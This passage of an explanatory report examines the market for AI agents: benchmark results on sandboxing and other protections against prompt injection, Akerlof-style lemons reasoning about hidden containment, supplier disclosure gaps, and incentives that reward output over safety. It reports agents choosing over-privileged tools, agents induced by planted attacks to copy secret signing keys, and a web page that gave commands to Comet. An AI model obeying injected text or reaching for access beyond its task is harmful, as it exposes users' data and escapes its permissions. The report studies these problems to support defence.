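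| 17 office tasks, GPT-6.2 Sol, no approver | Strict sandbox | 94% → 47% | 100% → 0% |
| 17 office tasks, GPT-6.2 Sol, no approver | FLOWSH | 94% → 59% | 100% → 0% |
| 17 office tasks, GPT-6.2 Sol, with approver | FLOWSH | 96% → 88% | 0% → 0% |
| 89 Terminal-Bench tasks, GPT-6.2 Sol, no approver | Strict sandbox | 78% → 2% | not tested |
| 89 Terminal-Bench tasks, GPT-6.2 Sol, no approver | FLOWSH | 78% → 62% | not tested |
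| 82 Terminal-Bench tasks, 12 combinations | Company restrictions | 73% → 65% | not tested |

The attack rates of 100% follow from Kim and colleagues' assumption that an attacker controls everything an agent does once it has read hostile text. They also used an ideal approver, who refused every attack and allowed everything else, so the row with an approver shows the best that FLOWSH could do. None of the AgentDojo attacks worked on GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, so a buyer who compared the two versions would have seen a 13-point drop in completed work and no gain in safety. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that the model may still be vulnerable to stronger attacks.

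### Protections that cost little or nothing

*HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best comparison of different protections. It tested six coding agents, all with the same underlying model, on 23 tasks containing planted attacks, and switched each product's protections on and off. Automatic checks counted how much of the real work each agent did and how many of the attacker's aims it carried out.

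| Protection switched on | Change in work checks passed | Change in attack checks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only mode | −34.0 points | −7.5 points |
| No network access | −24.5 points | −56.3 points |
| Approval of requests | −18.3 points | −66.4 points |
| Only listed commands allowed | −1.5 points | −48.1 points |
| Limits on which files the agent can use | +0.3 points | −48.1 points |
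| Limits on connected tools | +0.5 points | −28.1 points |
| Listed dangerous commands blocked | +5.2 points | −40.4 points |

Four of these protections stopped a large share of the attacks while causing almost no additional failures. The two that caused the most failures took away something the work required: 161 of the 162 additional failures with the network off were on checks that needed a network connection, and nearly all of those in read-only mode were on checks that needed the agent to save a change. In the approval test, another AI model did the approving, so the 18 points probably reflect requests it wrongly refused, and they don't include the time a person would have taken.

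Blocking dangerous commands led to more passes, partly because the agents took fewer wrong actions. About half of the additional passes came from two agents whose reports no longer contained secret signing keys, which the attack had induced them to copy. A buyer's pilot rarely includes an attack, so this gain would mostly disappear, and it may be hiding a small drop in performance caused by the blocking. But even a drop of a few points would be far smaller than the drop from turning off the network.

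Containment in the operating system can also have little effect on an agent's performance. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) describes Argus, which stops a single suspicious process or connection and lets the agent carry on. Argus lowered task completion by an average of 0.7 points across four models, and attaching it to an agent took about a fiftieth of a second.

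Agents sometimes use access they don't need. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tested eleven models and found that most of them sometimes chose a more powerful tool when a weaker one would have been enough, especially after a tool had failed. In a trial this could look like resourcefulness, because an agent with a powerful tool in reserve gets past the failure while one without it has to try again. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026), telling agents how powerful each tool is reduced these choices by up to 19 points. On most models, though, it mainly made the agent try the ordinary tools first, so it is no substitute for removing the powerful one.

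### What an audience notices

People watching a demonstration notice approval prompts, refused actions and long pauses, but not that the agent is running on an isolated machine or using short-lived credentials, which soon become useless to a thief and which software can renew without involving the user. They also don't notice an undo feature until somebody needs it. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) describes a middle level of access at which a coding agent can edit files and run tests inside an isolated workspace but cannot deploy anything. A demonstration that ends when the tests pass would look the same at that level as with full access.

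The same protection can be obvious to an audience in one product but not in another. Zhu and colleagues marked a project folder as untrusted, which is supposed to make an agent ignore the project's risky instructions and settings. Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, refused to start in all 40 trials. The other four agents with a comparable setting completed all their work and carried out fewer of the attacker's aims. An audience would have seen Gemini CLI fail, but would not have seen that the other agents were protected.

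Isolation can even make an agent look better, because an agent that can't do much damage doesn't need to ask permission as often. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reported in October 2025 that sandboxing had reduced permission prompts by 84% in the company's own use of Claude Code. This is a seller's figure about its own product, but the mechanism is plausible, and Kim and colleagues found something similar with FLOWSH, which holds an agent's file changes in a separate layer until a command finishes. It applies the changes automatically if they are all safe, and otherwise asks the user to approve or refuse them together. FLOWSH needed 1.2 approvals per completed office task and 0.4 per completed command-line task, compared with 6.7 and 9.7 for the loosely restricted agent. Of the 181 command-line runs it completed, 152 included no requests.

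A leak can't be undone in this way, so FLOWSH has to stop a doubtful network request before it leaves, then refuse it or ask for approval. Isolated machines have the same limit, and Anthropic warns that any sandbox with network access can still leak data the agent can read. Files can be protected from damage without interrupting the agent, but preventing theft often means interrupting a task that needs private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out.

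### Which designs lose a trial

Broad permissions therefore help most in trials of office agents that read outside messages, use private records and reply. A well-protected agent has to refuse some of these tasks, or ask about them, in front of the audience. Designs that turn off the network, allow only reading, fix the whole plan in advance or ask before every step will also tend to lose to a freer rival if the trial includes tasks that need the freedom. The trial probably will include such tasks if the freer agent's supplier picks them.

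Coding agents lose less when they are protected. A supplier can put one in an isolated workspace, limit its files and tools, and block the worst commands, and its score will fall by perhaps a point or two. A pilot of 100 tasks almost always reveals an advantage as large as Agent A's. But if the unprotected agent's advantage is only 0.7 points, the loss measured with Argus, an agent that would complete 90% of its tasks without protection finishes ahead of its protected version about 52% of the time and behind it about 39%. The result is then close to a coin toss, and the supplier gets no credit for the protection.

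## Can buyers tell a well-contained agent from a poorly contained one?

A supplier whose protections lower a coding agent's score by a point or two gets no credit for them in a pilot. The supplier could still charge more if buyers could recognise the protections some other way. If they can't, a well-known economic model predicts that suppliers may stop selling the better product.

### The market for lemons

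Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, explained the model with used cars. An owner knows whether a car is good or bad (a "lemon"), but a buyer doesn't. Both kinds therefore sell at the same price, which is too high for a lemon and too low for a good car. Owners of good cars tend to keep them, so most of the cars on sale are lemons.

The same could happen with agents. Suppose a well-contained agent is worth 100 to a buyer and costs 80 to supply, while an uncontained one is worth 40 and costs 30. The uncontained agent may do just as much work, but it is worth less because the buyer must pay for its incidents. If buyers could tell the two apart, both would sell. The contained agent would sell for between 80 and 100, and the uncontained one for between 30 and 40.

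Suppose buyers know only that half the agents on sale are contained. An agent picked at random is worth 70 on average, so buyers offer at most 70. The supplier of contained agents would lose 10 on every sale, so it leaves the market. Once buyers realise that only uncontained agents remain, they cut their offer to 40, and the supplier of those agents still makes a profit. A buyer who would have paid 90 for a contained agent can no longer get one, although a supplier could have provided it for 80.

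If a share *s* of the agents is contained, buyers offer at most

100*s* + 40(1 − *s*) = 40 + 60*s*

The contained supplier needs at least 80, so it stays only if *s* is at least two thirds.

| Share of agents that are contained | Most that buyers offer | Contained supplier's profit per sale | Uncontained supplier's profit per sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 55 | −25 | 25 |
| 1/2 | 70 | −10 | 40 |
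| 2/3 | 80 | 0 | 50 |
| 3/4 | 85 | 5 | 55 |
| 9/10 | 94 | 14 | 64 |

Uncontained agents are most profitable when nearly all their rivals are contained, because those rivals keep the price up. A software supplier, unlike the owner of a used car, can easily change what it sells. When three quarters of agents are contained, a contained supplier earns 5 per sale but could earn 55 by quietly dropping the containment. Even if a market starts with more than two thirds of its agents contained, enough suppliers could do this to push the share below two thirds, where the remaining contained suppliers can no longer cover their costs.

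Containment also comes in grades, which can make the problem worse. In Akerlof's main example, the quality of cars is spread evenly from 0 to 2, and buyers value every car at one and a half times what its owner does. At a price of 1, only owners of cars worth less than 1 to them will sell. Those cars have an average quality of 0.5, so they are worth an average of 0.75 to buyers, and nobody will pay 1. The same happens at every other price, so no car sells, even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

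A protected office agent can look worse than an unprotected one because it stops to ask for approval or refuses part of a task, whereas Akerlof's good cars look the same as the lemons. If buyers offered 5 less for the protected agent as a result, contained suppliers would need a share of three quarters to break even, up from two thirds. Frequent requests for permission might be a sign that an agent is contained, but they are an unreliable one, because some agents ask too many questions only because they are badly designed.

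The model shows what to expect if buyers cannot recognise containment and nothing else makes up for it. It doesn't show that the market for agents will collapse. People do buy good used cars, and Akerlof pointed out that guarantees, brand names and licences exist partly to deal with buyers' uncertainty about quality.

### Hidden quality in software

In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, used Akerlof's model to explain why bad security products tend to drive out good ones. Anderson's version has 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 lemons worth $1,000 each. Buyers who think the odds are even start by offering $2,000, but only lemons are for sale at that price. When buyers notice, the price drops to $1,000. Anderson wrote that security professionals often complained of this pressure on price and quality in the products and components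 they used. Their complaints are informed testimony, but the paper doesn't measure how much quality was lost.

Anderson also pointed out that software is expensive to develop and very cheap to copy, which changes how the lemons model applies to agents. A supplier that has already built a good sandbox loses little by selling it for 70. It has no reason to leave the market, but it also has little reason to spend money on better containment for the next version. Some protections, such as a second model that checks each action, cost money on every task, and a supplier could switch those off at any time. The lemons problem in software would therefore probably show up more often as protections that suppliers never build or later remove than as suppliers going out of business.

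Financial Cryptography's 2010 blog post *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* disputes Anderson's use of the model. It objects that Akerlof's seller knows the quality of the product, while sellers of security are as ignorant as their customers, and calls this a "Market for Silver Bullets". The post cites a survey by the research firm Forrester in which nearly every company rated its own security controls as equally effective, regardless of its spending or how many incidents it had suffered. The survey asked the companies that use the controls, so it is better evidence that buyers are ignorant than that sellers are, and the post concedes that it does not settle the matter.

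The objection is probably right about part of an agent's risk, since the supplier of Agent B, which causes a serious incident once in 20,000 tasks, may not know that rate any better than its customers do. Anderson's own paper gives a reason to doubt that sellers know everything about their products. In a program with a million bugs, an attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds about one, and a defender who tests for ten thousand times as long will probably have missed that bug.

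But the lemons problem doesn't require suppliers to know this much. A supplier knows whether it has paid for isolated machines, narrow credentials and a security team, even if it doesn't know how many incidents they prevent. If rivals that skip these measures get the same price, the supplier will notice that its spending brings in no extra revenue, which is enough to discourage that spending.

### What suppliers disclose

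Buyers could avoid the problem by reading about each product, if suppliers published enough. For their index, Staufer and colleagues tried to fill in 45 fields of information about each of 30 widely used agents from public sources. Eight of the fields concern safety. Across all 30 agents, 135 of the 240 safety fields had no public information.

| Information missing from public sources | Agents, out of 30 |
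|---|---|
| Results of the supplier's own safety tests | 25 |
| Anything about testing by third parties | 23 |
| Any documented isolation, such as a sandbox | 21 |
| Scores on capability benchmarks | 21 |
| Any documented guardrails | 9 |
| Any compliance standard | 5 |

Only nine suppliers documented isolation, the item closest to containment, mostly for coding and browser agents. Enterprise agents, which automate work such as sales and personnel administration, did worst, though they are the products organisations are most likely to buy centrally. They lacked information in 66% of their safety fields, compared with 44% for chat agents. Seven of the 13 enterprise agents had guardrails that the customer could set up, but no documented sandbox or other containment.

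Most suppliers documented a compliance standard, but these standards mainly cover how a company protects data and runs its systems. HubSpot says that an outside firm has tried to break into its Breeze agents, but it publishes neither the method nor the results, so buyers cannot tell whether the agents passed. Suppliers were more open to outside reports of security flaws, and 18 of the 30 agents were covered by a programme for receiving them.

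The AI Agent Index website lists 13 agents with frontier levels of autonomy. Developers have disclosed safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. All four come from companies that build their own models. In the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* (2026), Leon Staufer says that many developers address safety by describing the underlying language model and say little about the agent built on it. A report on the model is a poor substitute for one on the agent, because two agents can share a model and differ in their tools, permissions and isolation. It cannot help a buyer choose between the two email agents at the start of this reference if both run on the same model.

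Perplexity's Comet, an agent built into a web browser, is one of the most autonomous products in the index. Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation, third-party testing or documented sandbox for it. Perplexity had published research on defending against prompt injection, but no results for Comet. Buyers learned of one weakness from outside researchers, who showed in 2025 that a malicious web page could give commands to Comet.

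Missing documentation does not prove that an agent lacks a protection. The index uses "None found" where the researchers found nothing and "None" where they confirmed that a feature was absent. They read public material, mostly in English and Mandarin, and did not test the agents. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four companies sent substantial comments. The index describes the products as they stood on 31 December 2025, so its information is nearly a year old. A large customer can often get security documents by signing a confidentiality agreement, so it may have information that is not in the index.

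The counts therefore show how little a buyer can find out from public sources, not how many agents are well contained. This matters for the lemons model because a contained agent with no documentation looks like an uncontained one to the buyer.

Staufer also said that developers are much more forthcoming about what their agents can do than about safety. That is true of features and demonstrations, but the gap is smaller for test results. In the index, nine suppliers published capability scores and five published safety results. Most buyers have neither, which helps explain why they rely on trials.

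### Why silence might count as bad news

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued that if sellers can prove their quality cheaply, the good ones will, and buyers will assume the worst about the rest. This suggests that hidden quality should not stay hidden for long. Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog (2018) explains the reasoning.

Suppose four agents are worth 100, 80, 60 and 40 to a buyer, depending on how well their suppliers have contained them. If nobody discloses anything, buyers offer the average, 70. The supplier of the best agent therefore publishes proof of its containment and sells for 100. The three agents left are worth 60 on average, so the supplier of the agent worth 80 publishes proof too. That leaves an average of 50, and the supplier of the agent worth 60 follows. Only the worst supplier gains nothing by disclosing, and buyers offer it 40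 because they can work out why it is silent. Economists call this unravelling.

In this model, sellers of the best products are the first to disclose their quality, which is roughly the opposite of Akerlof's lemons model, where the best products leave the market first. Which model applies depends mainly on whether sellers can prove their claims.

If the argument held for AI agents, buyers would have assumed that the 25 suppliers that published no safety results were probably unsafe, and most of those suppliers would have published some. The index covers popular products, so publishing none evidently hasn't ruined these suppliers' sales. There are several plausible reasons.

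Proving that an agent is well contained may cost too much. In the example with two kinds of agent, the contained supplier earns at most 20 per sale, so it cannot afford proof that costs more than that. A small supplier may struggle to pay for a serious outside test, since the price is about the same however many customers it has.

A supplier may also have nothing conclusive to publish. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller whose tests are sometimes inconclusive. The seller announces good results and stays silent about bad ones, letting buyers suppose that the tests were inconclusive. Suppose half of all agents are contained, and half the suppliers of each kind have clear results. Suppliers of contained agents publish their results if they have them, and all other suppliers stay silent. One in three silent suppliers then has a contained agent, so a silent supplier's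 agent is worth 60 on average. A supplier can therefore charge 60 for an uncontained agent worth 40. The price would fall again if the suppliers of contained agents without clear results gave up, since 60 does not cover their costs. Clear results on serious incidents require thousands of tasks, so many honest suppliers probably have none.

Buyers may be too trusting. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the argument in a simple game where one player had private information and could choose whether to reveal it to another. The theory predicts that almost everyone will disclose, but players revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many of the receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. Buyers of agents get little such feedback, because a badly contained agent may run for months before anything goes wrong.

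According to the CLS Blue Sky Blog, suppliers may also say nothing because they are unsure what their audience wants to hear. A supplier that advertises how often its agent stops for approval may please the security officer in the meeting but put off the sales director. If the supplier does not know which of them will decide, it may leave the subject out of the presentation.

Even a truthful and credible disclosure helps only if buyers understand it. Zhang, Li and Bao (2026), in *AI as a Credence Good*, model two competing AI suppliers. Each can offer either a basic product or a more reliable but slower one, and a supplier that chooses the reliable product can pay to have its quality certified. A credence good is one whose quality is hard to judge even after use, such as a car repair or a medical treatment. In their model, the average advantage that buyers see in the reliable product is

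(share of buyers who understand the proof × value of the extra reliability) − cost of the inconvenience

Suppose containment adds 60 to an agent's value to a buyer and the delays it causes subtract 10. The contained agent is then better by 50. But if only one buyer in ten understands the proof of containment, the agent's average perceived advantage is 0.1 × 60 − 10 = −4, so it looks slightly worse than its rival. Zhang and colleagues show that both suppliers may then offer the low-quality product, even though buyers and suppliers together would be better off if one supplier offered the better product. They point out that, unlike in Grossman and Milgrom's argument, nobody in their model draws conclusions from silence. The paper contains no data on real buyers, so the one-in-ten figure is only an illustration, but limited comprehension seems realistic for a technical subject like sandboxing.

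### When claims cost nothing

The disclosure argument fails completely if suppliers can say whatever they like. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) argues that they already can when one agent chooses another. Public registries list agents and tools that other agents can call, usually through the Model Context Protocol or Agent2Agent, two common standards. A listing describes what a tool does and how to call it. The standards have no field for how often the tool gives the right answer, when anyone last tested it, or what evidence supports the listing's claims. A reliable agent and an unreliable one can therefore have identical listings.

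Mittal proves that when claims cost nothing to make and nobody checks them, the claims carry no information, and suppliers stop paying for reliability because they earn the same without it. In a small simulation, half the suppliers started with agents that were right 92% of the time, and the other half with agents that were right 55% of the time. Within a few rounds, nearly all the suppliers had stopped investing in reliability, and callers got correct answers only about 55% of the time. Errors also compound when agents delegate to each other, so a chain of three agents that are each right 85% of the time gives a correct result only about 61% of the time, if their errors are independent.

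Honest claims survive in the model when a supplier loses more than it gains by making false ones. In the simulation, the market switched from mostly false claims to mostly honest ones at exactly that point. The simulation used no real agents and Mittal chose all the numbers, so it illustrates the proof but provides no evidence about actual registries. The simulation is about whether agents give correct answers, but the reasoning also applies to containment.

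Buyers can use this condition to judge any proof a supplier offers. In the example with values of 100 and 40, an uncontained supplier that passes as contained can charge 60 more per sale. An honest supplier can spend at most 20 per sale on proof, so useful proof has to cost it less than 20 and cost an impostor more than 60. A polished demonstration and a web page saying that the company takes security seriously both fail this test, because each costs about the same whether or not the agent is contained.

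### Do buyers use information when they have it?

Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, studied how people behaved in a small market they built for AI systems. They recruited 330 people online and gave each of them 30 decisions, ten each on whether a skin mark looked cancerous, whether to approve a loan, and whether a hotel review was fake. For each decision, participants could answer themselves or hand it to one of ten AI systems, and they earned a small bonus for every correct answer.

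Good systems were right about 90% of the time and bad ones about 15%. The researchers expected people to be right about 55% of the time alone. Three, six or nine of the ten systems were bad, depending on the group, and the line-up changed after every decision so nobody could find a good system and keep using it. Participants learned after each decision whether the answer was correct.

Some groups saw only the names of the systems. Others also saw an accuracy score, but a third of the bad systems had a high score too. One group saw the accuracy score and the quality of the data behind each system, which together were enough to identify the good ones with certainty. The researchers tested this full disclosure with only 30 people, and only where nine of the ten systems were bad.

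| Bad systems out of ten | Correct answers expected from a system picked at random | Correct answers expected from a system with a high score | Decisions that participants handed over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% | 60% |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | 48% |
| 9 | 23% | 34% | 33% |

The expected results follow from the accuracy of the good and bad systems. The shares handed over combine the groups that saw only names with those that saw accuracy scores. Someone who was right 55% of the time and wanted to earn as much as possible would have used the systems every time when three were bad, and never when nine were bad unless full disclosure identified the good one. Participants adjusted in the right direction but by far too little, using the systems too little when most were good and too much when most were bad. Their estimates of how many were bad hardly improved with experience.

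The imperfect accuracy scores did not change how often people used the systems, but they helped people choose better ones, especially when fewer systems were bad. The scores added about 1.2 correct answers per ten decisions when three systems were bad, and about 0.8 when six were bad. When nine were bad, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

With full disclosure, people almost always picked a good system when they used one, and got about three more correct answers in every ten decisions than people who saw only names. But they handed over only 58% of their decisions, and so lost about five correct answers in 30 on average, even though they could see a system that was right 90% of the time. Erlei and colleagues suggest that people may have been overconfident, wanted to stay in control, or distrusted the systems for reasons the disclosure did not address.

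The experiment supports the idea that buyers can use a simple, incomplete label to avoid bad products, but it varied accuracy and data quality, not safety. A participant who chose a bad system usually found out within seconds, whereas a company that chooses a poorly contained agent may not find out for a year. Participants learned little from immediate feedback, so buyers of agents probably learn even less from rare incidents. The researchers also suggest that people might underestimate safety risks even with full disclosure.

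It also tested only the buyers' side of Akerlof's model. Prices were fixed, and the AI systems had no real sellers who could leave the market or lower quality. The participants were members of the public making quick decisions for small sums, and a company with a security team might do better.

### What a buyer can check

Unlike someone buying a used car, the buyer of an agent can see much of what makes it dangerous, and often decides it. A company that connects an agent to its email chooses which account to use and can read the list of permissions. It can issue the agent a narrow credential, whose limits it knows without relying on the supplier. It can also run the agent on a separate machine or require approval before the agent sends anything outside the company.

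| Feature of the agent | How a buyer can check it |
|---|---|
| Permissions | Read the access request, and test what the credentials allow |
| Isolation on the buyer's own machines | Have technical staff try to reach a blocked file or website from inside |
| Isolation on the supplier's servers | Rely mostly on the supplier's documents |
| Resistance to known kinds of prompt injection | Plant some attacks and see what the agent does |
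| Rare serious mistakes | Usually impossible in a pilot of ordinary length |
| Behaviour after a later update | Impossible before purchase |

These checks tell a buyer more about how much damage an incident would do than about how likely one is. Agents A and B differ only in how often they cause an incident, so a buyer choosing between them faces a lemons problem. But if one agent could reach only a copy of the company's files and the other could reach the originals, the buyer could find that out in an afternoon.

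Sellers can therefore prove much of an agent's containment to a buyer with the skill and time to look, so the premise that they cannot is too strong. The buyer mainly can't see how the agent behaves within its permissions, such as whether it obeys a hostile email or deletes the wrong folder. The buyer may also be unable to see a limit set in the supplier's own software, as with the email agent that has permission to send but only ever saves drafts. A careful buyer would have to take that limit on trust, and might reject this agent for one that needs fewer permissions but is less safe in practice.

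Broad permissions can become normal even in a market where anyone can see them, if they make life easier for the people whose choices matter. Anderson noted that the access controls in Windows NT, Microsoft's operating system for businesses in the 1990s, were often irrelevant because most applications ran with administrator privilege. A competent technician could have seen this on any machine. Anderson's explanation was that strict controls would have made work harder for application developers, and Microsoft needed those developers more than it needed the controls.

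TaoSecurity's *Excerpts from Ross Anderson / Tyler Moore Paper* (2007) quotes a distinction between hidden information and hidden action. A lemon is a case of hidden information, because only the seller knows the car's quality before the sale. Hidden action is something one party does that the other cannot observe. For example, a supplier can replace the model behind an agent after the sale without changing the product's name, and the new model may behave differently with the same permissions. Even perfect testing would tell a buyer only about the version tested.

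Suppliers have incomplete information too. HubSpot's Breeze agents ask for approval by default, but customers can set them to run automatically in the background. Staufer and colleagues describe the result as a joint product, since HubSpot cannot foresee every use and the customer cannot inspect the model's behaviour. If the agent then causes an incident, it may be hard to tell whether the supplier built it badly or the customer misconfigured it. A supplier with a well-contained product could get a bad reputation because customers turned the protections off.

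Contrary to the simplest version of the lemons model, well-contained agents have not disappeared from the market. At least nine of the 30 products in the index had some isolation at the end of 2025. Some suppliers probably have brands to protect, but isolation can also benefit the user directly. A sandboxed coding agent can work with fewer approval prompts, and buyers will pay for that even if they never think about safety. Office agents have less of this advantage, because protecting them often means interrupting the tasks that buyers want done. This may partly explain why so many enterprise suppliers offer optional guardrails and document no containment. Some of these agents also need containment less, since products like Breeze work mainly inside the customer's own databases, which limits the damage they can do elsewhere.

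## Who gains from the purchase, and who pays when the agent does damage?

A company can know exactly how risky an agent is and still buy it, if the person who chooses it doesn't bear the losses from its mistakes. Suppose everyone knows the true incident rates of Agent A and Agent B, and the company gives whichever agent it buys 500 tasks a week.

| Per year | Agent A | Agent B | No agent |
|---|---|---|---|
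| Value of completed work | $468,000 | $416,000 | $0 |
| Loss from incidents | $260,000 | $26,000 | $0 |
| Net value to the company | $208,000 | $390,000 | $0 |

A department head whose bonus depends on completed work will choose A, because it adds $52,000 a year to the figure the bonus is based on. A security team that answers only for incidents would prefer to have no agent. B is best for the company, but neither the department head nor the security team would choose it.

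The department head would not have to bear the whole loss to prefer B. If the company charged the department a share *s* of every incident, B would look better when

468,000 − 260,000*s* < 416,000 − 26,000*s*

which holds when *s* is above about 22%. If the cost of incidents goes to the IT or legal budget instead, *s* is zero and A wins.

A manager may also change jobs before an incident happens. An office with 50 tasks a week would have about 1.3 incidents a year on average with Agent A, and a 27% chance of none in the first year. A manager who leaves after a year may therefore have a record of higher output and no incidents.

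### Rewarding one duty out of two

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explained what happens when an employer can measure one of an employee's duties but not another. (The "agent" in the title is the employee, not software.) One of their examples is a factory worker paid a fixed amount per piece. If nobody measures how well the worker looks after the machine, the worker makes more pieces and neglects the machine. A department head who gets credit for closed tickets is in a similar position, because narrowing an AI agent's credentials and reading its logs takes time and closes no tickets.

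In the model, the employee divides effort between output and care. The employer sees an imperfect measure of output and no measure of care, and pays a fixed wage plus a reward *α* for each unit of measured output. Employees increase each kind of effort until a little more would cost them as much as it earns. Care earns nothing, so if the two compete for the employee's time, a higher *α* draws effort away from care. The best reward is

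*α* = (*B*₁ − *k* × *B*₂) / (1 + *r* × *σ*² × *m*)

*B*₁ is the value to the employer of a little more output, *B*₂ is the value of a little more care, and *k* is the care lost for each unit of effort added to output. The denominator lowers the reward when the employee dislikes risk (*r*), luck affects measured output (*σ*²), and extra effort quickly becomes more burdensome (*m*).

Suppose an additional hour of output is worth £50, an additional hour of care is worth £80, and each additional hour of output takes half an hour from care. Even if the employer can measure output perfectly, the best reward for output is 50 − 0.5 × 80 = £10 an hour, a fifth of what the output is worth. If each additional hour of output took three quarters of an hour from care, the best reward would be −£10, so any bonus for output would do harm.

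In the extreme case, the employee finds an hour of either duty equally tiring, so any bonus for output takes all the effort away from care. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that if the neglected duty is essential, a fixed wage is best, even for an employee who doesn't mind risk. They assume that people will do some work without a bonus and will divide their time as the employer asks. That seems reasonable for most salaried managers, but less so for a salesperson on commission.

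The paper is mainly theoretical but cites evidence from fast food. Chains such as McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30% of their restaurants and franchised the rest. Franchisees kept at least 90% of additional sales, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically got no explicit bonus for sales or profit. A franchisee owns the business and loses money if it deteriorates, so the chain can safely offer a strong reward for sales. By the same reasoning, a small-firm owner who connects an agent to the firm's only mailbox has good reason to be careful, but a manager in a large company has less at stake.

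Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend putting duties that are easy to measure in one job and duties that are hard to measure in another. A company with a department focused on productivity and a separate security team seems to follow this advice. But the advice works best when the duties can be separated, and a single decision about an agent's permissions affects both output and risk. The department will tend to grant too much access if it makes that decision, while a security team that answers only for incidents will tend to grant too little.

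Barry's *Enterprises Are Handing Over Authority and Calling It a Software Purchase* describes departments that bring in an agent for speed and security teams that find out after it has access. Barry cites an EY poll in which 85% of technology leaders put speed to market and repeated improvement first, while 15% insisted on full validation before launch. In the same research, more than half of department-level AI projects had no formal approval or oversight. The poll covers AI projects of every kind, not just agents. Several of the people Barry interviewed sell AI products or advice, so they benefit if buyers worry about governance.

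### What the productivity measures count

In one survey, 80% of teams that build agents gave productivity as a purpose and 12% gave risk reduction. Unsurprisingly, most measures of success measure output. Four common measures each leave out something different.

| Measure | What raises it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Code submissions | Writing more changes | Whether anybody reviewed or needed them |
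| Hours saved | Fewer approvals and interruptions | Other people's checking time, and incidents |
| Usage targets | Any use of AI, necessary or not | Whether the task was worth doing |
| Length of unattended runs | Fewer stops for human approval | The chance of a serious error along the way |

A figure for hours saved counts the time an employee spends approving actions only as time lost. In the email example, it would show the full-access agent's £2 advantage per task but not its £19.80 of additional risk.

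The length of unattended runs favours risk most directly, because it measures autonomy itself. It is a fair measure of how long a model can keep working, and Anthropic promoted Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 as able to work for more than 30 hours. But a manager who rewards long runs also rewards removing checkpoints. If each step has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a serious error, as in the email example, a run of 1,000 steps has about a 1% chance of at least one. Good containment can make a long run safe, but it doesn't raise an agent's score on this measure.

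The best evidence on rewarding code submissions comes from a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their output within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests (proposed code changes that the company accepted) per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly submissions per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3. The researchers compared developers before and after they started using AI, removed changes that affected everyone in the same month, and attributed a 1.46-fold increase to adopting and using AI. They could not tell how much of the rest of the rise also came from AI.

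The developers do not seem to have gamed the target. The median submission grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests they did not split their work into smaller pieces. Features and bug fixes increased faster than routine maintenance, and the share of submissions that reversed an earlier change fell slightly.

The target did not include code review, which changed a great deal. The company's total submissions grew 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The share of submissions that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review spread from about 19% of submissions to 84%. If those shares apply to the total volume, the number of submissions that no person reviewed grew about ninefold.

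This is close to what Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts, although the study did not examine bonuses, and the company deliberately moved some review to software. The study does not show whether quality fell, because reversals and quick fixes miss some defects and incidents, as He and colleagues warn. Reversals per developer rose by about 1.4 times because there were so many more submissions. A serious incident that occurs once in 20,000 submissions would also become more frequent as volume grew, without noticeably changing the reversal rate.

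Public software projects provide weaker evidence of the same kind. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source projects from 224 organisations that develop AI. People reviewed about 80% of the submissions with no trace of AI, and the rate for AI-assisted ones was typically about 8 points lower. That gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor. Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the rate dropped below 30%, but it had been only about 50% in early 2024, before agents were in use. Some of these contributors evidently worked with little review before they had agents.

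Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). A company that rewarded coding activity could overstate the gain in releases about sixfold, and releases that nobody downloads may be worth little.

The two studies suggest different problems with rewarding volume. In the company that He and colleagues studied, the extra submissions were apparently real work, but people checked a smaller share of them. Demirer, Musolff and Yang's result suggests that much of the extra work never reaches a user, so a manager who accepts more risk to get twice as many submissions may get far less than twice the value.

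### Amazon's usage targets

Amazon set a target for more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week. An internal leaderboard, Kirorank, scored staff on their activity on Kiro, Amazon's AI development platform. According to Human Resources Director's *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* (2026), some employees climbed the rankings by giving agents unnecessary tasks, which used computing capacity that Amazon had to pay for. Amazon has since closed the leaderboard and says it was never a formal or approved tool.

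Amazon told employees that these figures would not affect their performance reviews, but The Decoder quotes an employee who said that managers looked at them and that tracking them created "perverse incentives". 404 Media reports that another employee cheated after managers complained that they weren't using AI enough. These anonymous accounts show that some people gamed the figures, but not how many. At Meta, an employee built a leaderboard to rank about 85,000 workers by how much text they had AI models process (Fortune, 2026).

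An unnecessary task creates risk without any benefit. If the agent were as dangerous as Agent A, each such task would cost the company an average of $10 in incidents, on top of the computing bill.

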